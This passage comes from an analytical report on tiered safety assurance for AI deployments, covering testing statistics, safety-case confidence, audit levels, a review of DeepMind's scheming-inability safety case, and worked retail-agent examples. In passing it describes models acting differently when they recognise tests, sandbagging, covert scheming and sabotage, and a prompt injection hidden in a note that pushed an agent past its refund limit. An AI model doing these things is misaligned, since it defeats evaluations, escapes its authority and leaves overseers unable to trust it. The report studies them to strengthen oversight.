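These numbers depend on the trials being an independent random sample of what the system will encounter in use. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this is demanding because testers need an accurate picture of how people will use the system, a test environment that reproduces the real one, and a correct way of deciding whether each trial succeeded.

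Suppose a developer writes 30 questions about drug doses and has a model reword each one 100 times. If the rewording rarely affects the answer, the resulting 3,000 prompts provide little more evidence than 30 trials. A grader that misses half of all wrong answers also weakens the evidence, because 3,000 independent trials with no detected errors then support an upper limit on the error rate of 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000.

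*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues that statistical evaluation of software generally makes unwarranted assumptions and gives overly optimistic failure rates, because software defects are not like random hardware failures. A model that always gets one particular drug wrong has the same kind of defect. Its failures look random only because patients who need that drug arrive unpredictably, so a test without failures on an adult ward is poor evidence of how the model will perform on a children's ward.

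A capable model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test, perhaps because the patients have implausible names or the database is nearly empty. If it recognises nine tests in ten and is always careful in those, only 300 of 3,000 trials reveal how it behaves in real use. A clean result then supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the result supports no limit, and running more of the same tests doesn't help. Testers can make recognition harder by replaying real requests in a copy of the real system, but they can't be sure from the answers alone that this has worked.

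Attackers also break the assumption, because they choose the inputs. They can repeat an attack many times, too. By the same arithmetic as for clean trials, an attack with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success on each attempt has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000.

Srivastava treats a misuse test result as valid only for the effort and the version tested, because attackers respond to the system and its controls. Finding that five skilled testers with full knowledge of the safeguards failed to defeat them in 400 hours would be more useful than a failure rate. A higher tier could require more hours, skill or inside knowledge. Even then, the result would not give the probability that the next attacker will fail.

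### Confidence in a whole safety case

A safety case has to combine test results with other evidence, and small doubts add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of one, which supports the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three components cover the seven days: monitoring detects every new attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five, and the system goes offline within one more. The other four concern the reasoning and the quality of the evidence.

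Barrett and colleagues first gave the components invented confidence values between 60 and 90 per cent. Multiplying them gave about 17 per cent for the whole fragment. Their figure of 99.3 per cent for each component came from working backwards from 95 per cent overall, using two methods:

- Product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 99.27 per cent.
- Sum of doubts: 7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* = 99.29 per cent.

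The figure depends on three assumptions, one of which is that all the components are equally certain. If the developer can reach only 98 per cent certainty for monitoring, the other six components need about 99.5 per cent each.

The components may not be independent. The same staff and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so all three could fail together. In the extreme case where all seven components are true or false together, 95 per cent confidence in each would be enough for 95 per cent overall. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only the first, multiplying the confidence levels, requires it. The chance that at least one component is false can never exceed the sum of the separate doubts, so a developer who can't show independence can still use the second method, adding the doubts, to set a cautious upper limit on that chance.

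The most important assumption is that every component is necessary. A developer can sometimes support a claim with two separate arguments, either of which would be enough. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that at least one is sound is 96 per cent. Most of this gain disappears if both arguments rely on the same test data.

The calculation also penalises thoroughness. A case with 50 necessary components needs about 99.9 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall, although an argument in many small steps may be easier to check than one in a few large steps. A regulator that set a numerical threshold for each tier would encourage developers to leave out claims or inflate the confidence values, which are mostly judgements.

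The numbers are more useful for deciding what to investigate next. With the invented values, settling one doubt about monitoring raised overall confidence from 17 to 25 per cent, while settling one about shutdown raised it only to 20 per cent. Barrett and colleagues also recommend explicitly assigning outside reviewers to find flaws in the case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

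### Evidence that could grow with the tier

The dispute over integrity levels suggests a way to choose requirements for AI. Where possible, a higher tier should demand a result that could have come out badly, in addition to an activity that someone can tick off. A workable gradation might look like this:

| Evidence | Low tier | Middle tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The team that built the system | A separate department with its own reporting line | An outside body with no commercial stake in the result |
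| Access | The finished product | Logs, instructions and a version with safeguards switched off | Also model internals, incident records and staff interviews |
| Argument | A short written rationale | A structured safety case | A safety case that outside reviewers have tried to refute |
| Test of the overseer | None, and no credit for oversight | Planted errors before launch | Planted errors throughout use, at normal workload |
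| Monitoring | User complaints and occasional samples | Automatic alerts to a named person | Continuous monitoring, with drills that test the monitor |
| Expiry | A fixed review date | Retesting after significant changes | No reliance on affected evidence after a major change until someone repeats the test |

The reviewers in the first row correspond roughly to steps on Srivastava's four-step scale of independence. Independence removes a motive to overlook problems, but it doesn't make a test better. An outside body that sees only the finished product may learn less than a competent colleague with access to the logs. A higher tier should therefore require both a more independent reviewer and greater access. Testing without safeguards is especially informative because it shows what would happen if an attacker got past them.

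Srivastava rates each safeguard separately on a four-step scale: it exists, someone has reviewed its design, tests have shown that it meets a threshold set in advance, and an independent party has verified those tests. Where the harm would be severe or irreversible, a developer can claim credit for a safeguard only if it has reached at least the third step. A written rule that a pharmacist must approve every dose would be on the first step.

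Tests of overseers should also count how often they stop correct actions. A pharmacist who rejected every dose would catch every planted error but make the agent useless. Srivastava treats the claim of oversight as refuted if the reviewer cannot block or reverse an action, whatever share of errors the reviewer notices.

The hospital should also test its monitoring, for example by inserting a harmless fake overdose into the records and measuring how long the named person takes to respond.

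Nobody has tested whether tiering requirements in this way reduces accidents. For aviation, Daniels suggests verifying the same software to Levels D, C, B and A in turn and counting the defects that each extra stage finds. This experiment would carry over well to AI. A developer could plant 50 known faults in a deployment and have separate teams assess it at each tier. If the high-tier team found hardly any more faults than the low-tier team, the extra requirements would not be worth imposing.

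### When evidence expires

An aircraft's flight software may stay the same for years, but a provider may replace an AI model several times a year. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make any declaration of assurance conditional on continued work to maintain it, including new checks at intervals or after particular events.

Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. Srivastava proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on and how strongly, and suggests these default responses to a change:

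| The evidence depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Evidence is invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

If the provider replaces the model behind the hospital's dosing agent, the measured error rate is no longer valid, because it depends critically on the model. The pharmacists' success in catching planted errors depends partly on the model, since a new one may make different-looking mistakes, so the hospital should repeat that test. The tests of the dose checker remain valid if they covered every dose a model might propose. Evidence about simple guards is therefore easier to maintain as well as to obtain.

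The table has a gap that Srivastava acknowledges. Twenty patches could together change a system as much as one major update without triggering a retest, so a company also needs a limit on accumulated changes.

Frequent updates also limit how much a deployer can learn from experience. At 500 doses a day, the hospital needs about 60 days without an error to support an error rate below 1 in 10,000. If the provider changes the model every month, no version is in use for long enough. The hospital could ask the provider to keep the old version available for longer, or pool results with other hospitals that use the same version in the same way. In both cases, someone would need to check whether the doses were right, because unnoticed errors would be counted as correct doses.

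### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for grading evidence about the largest AI developers. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank how much confidence an outside audit can provide.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors still take on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through its ordinary interface, with safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
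| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, training and test logs, safety cases, past incidents and staff | That the parts they sample are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
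| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Each level requires less trust than the one before. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new cyberattacks. That conclusion would not cover abilities that take skill to draw out, or anything the company had hidden. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one in use, and look for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test).

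Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged that nobody could yet carry out the top two levels. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Some of them work for groups that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and the proposal would create work for such groups. However, the proposal's descriptions of what each level cannot detect are unusually frank.

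Integrity levels set the required assurance work according to how dangerous a system is. The AALs describe the work, but Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave open how dangerous a system has to be to need each level. They also say that every finding should state the conditions under which it holds and should lapse automatically when a key condition no longer does, which may happen within days or weeks.

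They also audit a company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. That suits risks such as theft of a model or a flawed update sent to every customer, which no hospital can assess. But Redmill warned against assigning a SIL to a part outside the system it will work in, and the same mistake would be easy to make with an audited model. An AAL-2 audit of the developer could show that the model's published test results are genuine. The hospital would still have to test its dose limits, its permissions and its pharmacists.

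## Rules for assigning a tier to an AI deployment, with worked cases

Brundage and colleagues grade the evidence an audit can provide, but someone still has to decide how much evidence a particular deployment needs. One way is to decide by severity, exposure and controllability, which a group of outside reviewers tried on a frontier model in 2026.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* includes a criticality rating because the reviewers needed to know how much rigour to expect, and DeepMind had not published a rating. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents, so DeepMind may have analyses they never saw.

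They had trouble establishing what they were rating. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, or had published it only as research. They also couldn't tell whether the "AI model" in the main claim included tools, memory and safeguards. So they wrote their own description of the deployed system, with eleven components, including the agent's memory, its access controls and the person who approves its work. DeepMind's evaluations had tested only one of the eleven, the language model.

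| Rating | The reviewers' judgement | Their main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Highest level | The safety case concerns severe harm, and possible outcomes include attacks on critical infrastructure and worldwide disruption of Google's services |
| Exposure | Substantial | Google's systems serve billions of people, and even DeepMind alone develops AI with worldwide effects |
| Controllability | Uncertain | Scheming would be covert, and DeepMind did not describe its oversight in enough detail |

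The reviewers concluded that criticality was high. They wrote that a car or aircraft system with a similar profile would need a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, diverse evidence and independent assessment.

The severity rating is sound, though almost automatic, since any safety case about severe harm would get the same rating. The reviewers were also right not to lower it in response to DeepMind's argument that the model couldn't scheme. Criticality determines how good that argument has to be, so the argument can't be a reason to lower it.

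The exposure rating is the weakest because its reasons concern how many people a failure could reach, which the reviewers had already counted under severity. Exposure as car engineers use the term would depend on how often the model does work in which it could cause severe harm, such as editing the code of a monitoring system. DeepMind published no figures on how often the model does such work.

The reasons for the controllability rating apply to covert sabotage but less well to the reviewers' other scenarios, in which an employee mistakenly gives a model too much access. Car engineers would rate each event separately and use the worst level, so the overall conclusion holds as long as sabotage is in scope.

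The reviewers did not assign class numbers. If the highest severity is S3, substantial exposure is E3 or E4, and uncertain controllability is C2 or C3, the sum is between 8 and 10, which corresponds to ASIL B through ASIL D. "High criticality" is therefore a reasonable conclusion but too broad to select a tier.

More documents would have narrowed it. The reviewers looked for a list of hazards with their causes and severity, targets for reducing risk, a test linked to each safety requirement, and an estimate of the remaining risk. DeepMind described three threats (sabotage of code, of research and of decisions) but did not rate them. Without a target, nobody can say how much evidence would be enough. The reviewers add that these gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

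### Four ways to treat the human factor

An assessor who is unsure how controllable a deployment is still has to choose a class. One rule is to give credit only for measured performance. Overseers who stop 95 per cent of planted errors earn C2, while untested overseers earn no credit. Srivastava adds that where harm would be severe or irreversible, the team that built or runs the system must not measure the overseers' performance itself.

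The best argument for this rule is that it rewards effective oversight. If a company gives its reviewers fewer cases and their success rate rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its tier falls. Small deployments, however, take a long time to test. A shop that sends 50 AI-drafted messages a day, one of them with a planted error, needs 29 working days without a miss to support C2 and 299, more than a year, to support C1. Srivastava also warns that such tests are costly and that people can game them, for instance by planting errors that are easy to spot.

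A company could instead assume C3 unless someone shows otherwise. The result is the same when there is no evidence, but this rule also accepts arguments from design or expert judgement, such as that every payment is held for a day before it is sent. The burden of proof falls on the company, which knows most about its own staff. But a company with a harmless product may not find it worthwhile to argue for a better class, and would then have to do unnecessary work or abandon the product. The rule also depends on what counts as showing otherwise, since Boeing had simulator tests to support its mistaken assumption about 737 MAX pilots.

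Another option is to count autonomy as an aggravating factor. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that help engineers. Its matrix combines four levels of autonomy, from "assisted" to "fully automated", with three levels of impact to give one of four risk levels. The paper relates impact to severity and autonomy to controllability, but leaves exposure out of the matrix.

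The first example is a tool that checks engineering requirements and suggests better wording. A user approves every change, so the tool has low autonomy. Its impact is medium, and its risk is therefore low. The second is a system that tells people with little legal expertise whether a law applies to them. It is fully automated and has high impact, so its risk is high.

Autonomy is easy to establish from a system's design, and there is reason to consider it when assigning a tier. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that harmful behaviour becomes more likely as agents gain autonomy. OSFI, Canada's financial regulator, has adopted a rating scheme for models in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027. The law firm Torkin Manes lists autonomy among the factors to consider in the ratings.

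But this measure, like Feng and colleagues' levels, describes only a person's nominal role. Otten and colleagues rate the requirements tool as low-risk partly because they expect the user to detect any deviation immediately, which most of the Claude Code testers failed to do. Adding an "approve" button to the legal tool would lower its autonomy, although its users would be no better at recognising a wrong answer. A worthless approval step can therefore improve a deployment's rating under this rule. Otten and colleagues suggest bringing in a legal expert, which would help, and acknowledge that their framework still needs validation.

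Autonomy is also easy to count twice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes both autonomy and the chance of detecting harm in its severity ratings, which it describes as illustrative and not empirically validated. Adding a controllability rating to these would penalise the same weakness again. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated in May, avoids some of this confusion by separating what an agent can do from how freely it decides what to do.

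The last rule is to classify by inherent consequence and ignore safeguards. In R-BED, Srivastava's untested proposal, a system is high-consequence if the harm it could do is severe or irreversible, whatever safeguards it has. The Canadian guideline similarly starts from inherent risk, which institutions must assess for each model, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions imposes risk management requirements*. Ignoring safeguards prevents a company from getting a lower class by overestimating its reviewers, and keeps the class correct if a safeguard fails.

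The drawback is that companies have less incentive to build good oversight, since a company with excellent reviewers gets the same class as one with none. Srivastava's scheme partly restores the incentive by counting tested safeguards when a company decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable and how closely to monitor it. By default, a system that could do severe harm needs a weekly human review and a new authorisation every 90 days. If independent tests have verified its safeguards, its evidence is current and it can detect harm quickly, these intervals lengthen to a month and 180 days, but no further. Srivastava presents the intervals as illustrations. Srivastava also proposes seven hypotheses, including that the scheme's rules block decisions that experts consider unsupported, but nobody has tested any of them.

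### One agent in three uses

This example and its ratings are invented. A retailer uses the same agent for three jobs. All three would rate S0 on the car industry's severity scale because nobody gets hurt, so the example rates severity by loss instead. S1 is a loss to one customer that the retailer can put right, S2 is a loss to many customers, and S3 is the permanent loss of records that the business needs. All three jobs come up every day, so each has an exposure rating of E4.

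- Drafting: the agent writes messages about refunds, and an employee checks and sends them. A wrong message might refuse money that a customer is owed (S1).
- Refunds: the agent issues refunds of up to £200, and a clerk can cancel any of them within a day. If it misreads the returns policy, it could make the same mistake with thousands of customers (S2).
- Database: the agent changes the live customer database, and an engineer approves each command. A wrong command could delete the records and their backups (S3).

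Suppose the retailer first assumes that its staff would stop at least 99 per cent of errors in each job. It then plants errors and finds that they stop 96 per cent in drafting, 92 per cent in refunds and 40 per cent in database work. The sum rule gives these levels:

| Use | C1 assumed for all | Class from the tests | C3 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting (S1, E4) | 6: QM | C2, 7: A | 8: B |
| Refunds (S2, E4) | 7: A | C2, 8: B | 9: C |
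| Database (S3, E4) | 8: B | C3, 10: D | 10: D |

The database job is the most dangerous, and the untested assumption also causes the largest error there, lowering the level from D to B. Assuming the worst for all three corrects this error but also raises drafting from QM to B, which means a lot of work for a tool that helps someone write emails. The retailer could avoid this by exempting S1 uses, provided it can easily correct mistakes and customers can easily report them. For everything else, it should start at C3 and lower the class only when tests justify it.

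Ranking these jobs by autonomy alone would put them in the wrong order. The refund job would rank highest because refunds go out without approval, while a person approves every output in the drafting and database jobs.

Classifying by inherent consequence identifies a hazard the table omits, the disclosure of customer data. In Srivastava's hypothetical example, a refund agent's wrong payments would do only moderate, partly reversible harm. But the agent can also read customers' accounts, and showing one customer's data to another can't be undone, so the system is high-consequence. The retailer rated only one hazardous event for each job, and should add disclosure as a separate event for any job that gives the agent access to accounts.

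The £200 limit is also hard to classify, because Srivastava judges inherent risk by the agent's intended authority but counts limits on that authority as safeguards. If the limit is part of the agent's authority, a single refund can do little harm. If it is a safeguard, the assessor has to ignore it and assume the agent could refund any sum. The retailer can resolve this by rating failure of the limit as a separate hazardous event and applying the resulting requirement to the software that enforces the limit.

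In Srivastava's example, instructions hidden in a note led the agent to attempt a refund above its limit in 3 of 20 tests. A separate check on the server blocked all 60 attempts that testers forced through the agent, which suggests that the check fails less than about 6 per cent of the time. Srivastava considers this enough for a 30-day pilot on 5 per cent of customer requests, but not for general release.

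### How many errors get through

The class does not show how much harm to expect. For that, the retailer needs a second calculation:

harmful actions that get through = number of actions × share that are harmful × share that overseers miss

Suppose the refund agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 0.1 per cent of them, or 10, are harmful. If overseers stop 90 per cent of those, one gets through each day. If they stop half, five get through, and if they do no better than the Claude Code testers, between eight and nine do.

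Overseers who stop 50 per cent of errors and those who stop 89 per cent are both C3, yet the first group lets through more than four times as many. The class also does not depend on volume. If the agent's work grows to 100,000 actions a day and overseers still stop 90 per cent of the harmful ones, they stay at C2 while 10 harmful actions get through each day, as many as the agent would have taken at the old volume with no overseers.

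The overseers probably wouldn't keep up that success rate. Reading 10,000 actions for 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours, or a full day's work for eleven people. If the retailer employs half that many and doesn't use software to choose what they read, they can stop at most half the harmful actions. The retailer might do better to improve the agent. If it reduced the harmful share to 0.02 per cent, overseers who stopped half the harmful actions would also let through one a day.

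Whether one wrong refund a day is acceptable depends on severity. At £100 each, wrong refunds would cost £36,500 a year, which a retailer of this size could probably absorb. If the agent also makes 20 database changes a day and the same share are harmful, it will make a harmful change every 50 days. If overseers stop 90 per cent of these, one will still get through every 500 days, which is far too often if it could destroy the business.

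### Leveson's objection

These calculations need a failure rate, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), criticises the usual table of severity against likelihood because likelihood is "impossible to predict with any accuracy" (*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, 2019). Past failures happened in older systems used in other conditions, and almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. Assessors also tend to consider failures one at a time and to assume that operators will respond correctly, even though investigators often blame operators after an accident.

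Leveson's examples come from military projects. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated loss of external communications as relatively unlikely, although lost communication had contributed to a friendly-fire accident in 1994. A new naval vessel collided with a nuclear submarine within two months of entering service. Leveson's group had identified what sounds like the same scenario, but the project had ignored its analysis. Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from projects her own group analysed. But she knows of no scientific study showing that such tables predict accidents.

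She proposes rating the strength of the controls instead. Analysts first use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding commands that would be unsafe in some situation and working out why a person or a computer might give them. They then rank the best available control for each cause. The examples in the right-hand column apply the ranking to the retailer's database.

| Strength | What the control does | Database example |
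|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | Eliminates the cause through design, with high assurance | The agent's account can't delete records |
| 2 | Makes the cause rarer or limits it through design | The agent can change only a few records at a time |
| 3 | Detects the problem and reduces its effects | Software notices missing records and restores them |
| 4 (weakest) | Relies on training and procedures alone | Engineers learn to read each command carefully |

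The engineer's approval, which the retailer had counted on to stop 99 per cent of errors, would therefore rank at or near the bottom. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, builds on the idea by proposing a risk table that uses the effectiveness of safeguards instead of probability. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) still argues that standard methods, including probabilistic risk assessment, rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents.

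The objection applies only partly to the car industry's table, which has no rating for how likely the software is to fail. It does apply to any controllability rating that assumes people will respond correctly, and to Khlaaf, who rates AI hazards by severity and likelihood but calls estimating AI failure probabilities an open problem. In Khlaaf's example of a model that produces biased text, the likelihood is "occasional", meaning between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, that would be 10 to 1,000 harmful actions a day.

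However, a company can measure how often an agent makes common errors. A helicopter rarely loses its instruments, but an agent may take thousands of similar actions a day and leave a record of each. If the retailer checks 3,000 randomly chosen refunds and finds no harmful ones, it can support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are harmful for that version of the agent and that mix of customers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how a language model can read agents' records and score the severity of each error from 0 to 10. This would let a company check far more actions, though people would need to check some of the scores.

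Sampling can't show how often an agent will make a catastrophic mistake it has never made before, or what it will do when someone attacks it. For those events, the strength of the controls is a better guide. Leveson admits that the link between stronger controls and fewer accidents is also an assumption, but prefers it to invented probabilities. Her ranking would put a badly configured permission above a well-drilled team, so the controls still need testing. The retailer should sample its refunds to measure the error rate, but it shouldn't wait for a failure rate before removing the agent's ability to delete the database.

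### When to rate a deployment again

DeepMind intended its safety case to cover "immediate successors" of the model for four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was not tied to anything measurable, and recommended a new assessment after a model update, a jump in capability, a change in how widely people use the system, or new information about threats. Srivastava adds incidents, near misses, any expansion of the agent's authority and a fixed expiry date to these triggers. For Canadian banks and insurers, Mondaq's *Model risk management for federally regulated financial institutions* notes that a model's risk rating may change during its life and needs review after a material event.

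Re-rating a deployment is different from retesting it. If the refund agent gains access to the database, its old tests may still be valid for refunds, but its severity and exposure ratings will be wrong.

| Change | Ratings to review | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | Severity and exposure | The refund agent can now edit customer records |
| New model or major update | Controllability, and severity if the agent can do more | The new version writes more persuasive explanations for its mistakes |
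| More work for each overseer | Controllability | A clerk who checked 200 refunds a day now checks 400 |
| More customers or copies | Severity of a shared failure | One faulty update would now affect ten countries |
| Newly published attack | Exposure | Customers learn which wording gets a refund |
| Weaker recovery | Severity | The company moves its backups to an account the agent can use |
| Incident or near miss | Any rating it contradicts | A refund error reaches 3,000 customers before anyone notices |

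Some of these changes happen too gradually to trigger a review. If the number of refunds grows by 5 per cent a month, it doubles in just over 14 months, though no single month looks unusual. The retailer should therefore set a threshold for review in advance, such as the largest daily workload at which it has tested its clerks.

IMDA recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. Planting a few errors would help the retailer tell whether a falling override rate means a better agent or less attentive staff.

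Companies that often have to rate many deployments will be tempted to use a language model. Wu and colleagues compared 18 language-model set-ups with a simple set of fixed rules for rating car hazards. The best set-up for each rating beat the rules. The rules beat 12 of the 18 set-ups on severity and 13 on controllability, but did worse than all 18 on exposure. Companies could reasonably use a language model to flag ratings that look out of date, but a person should confirm any change that lowers a tier.
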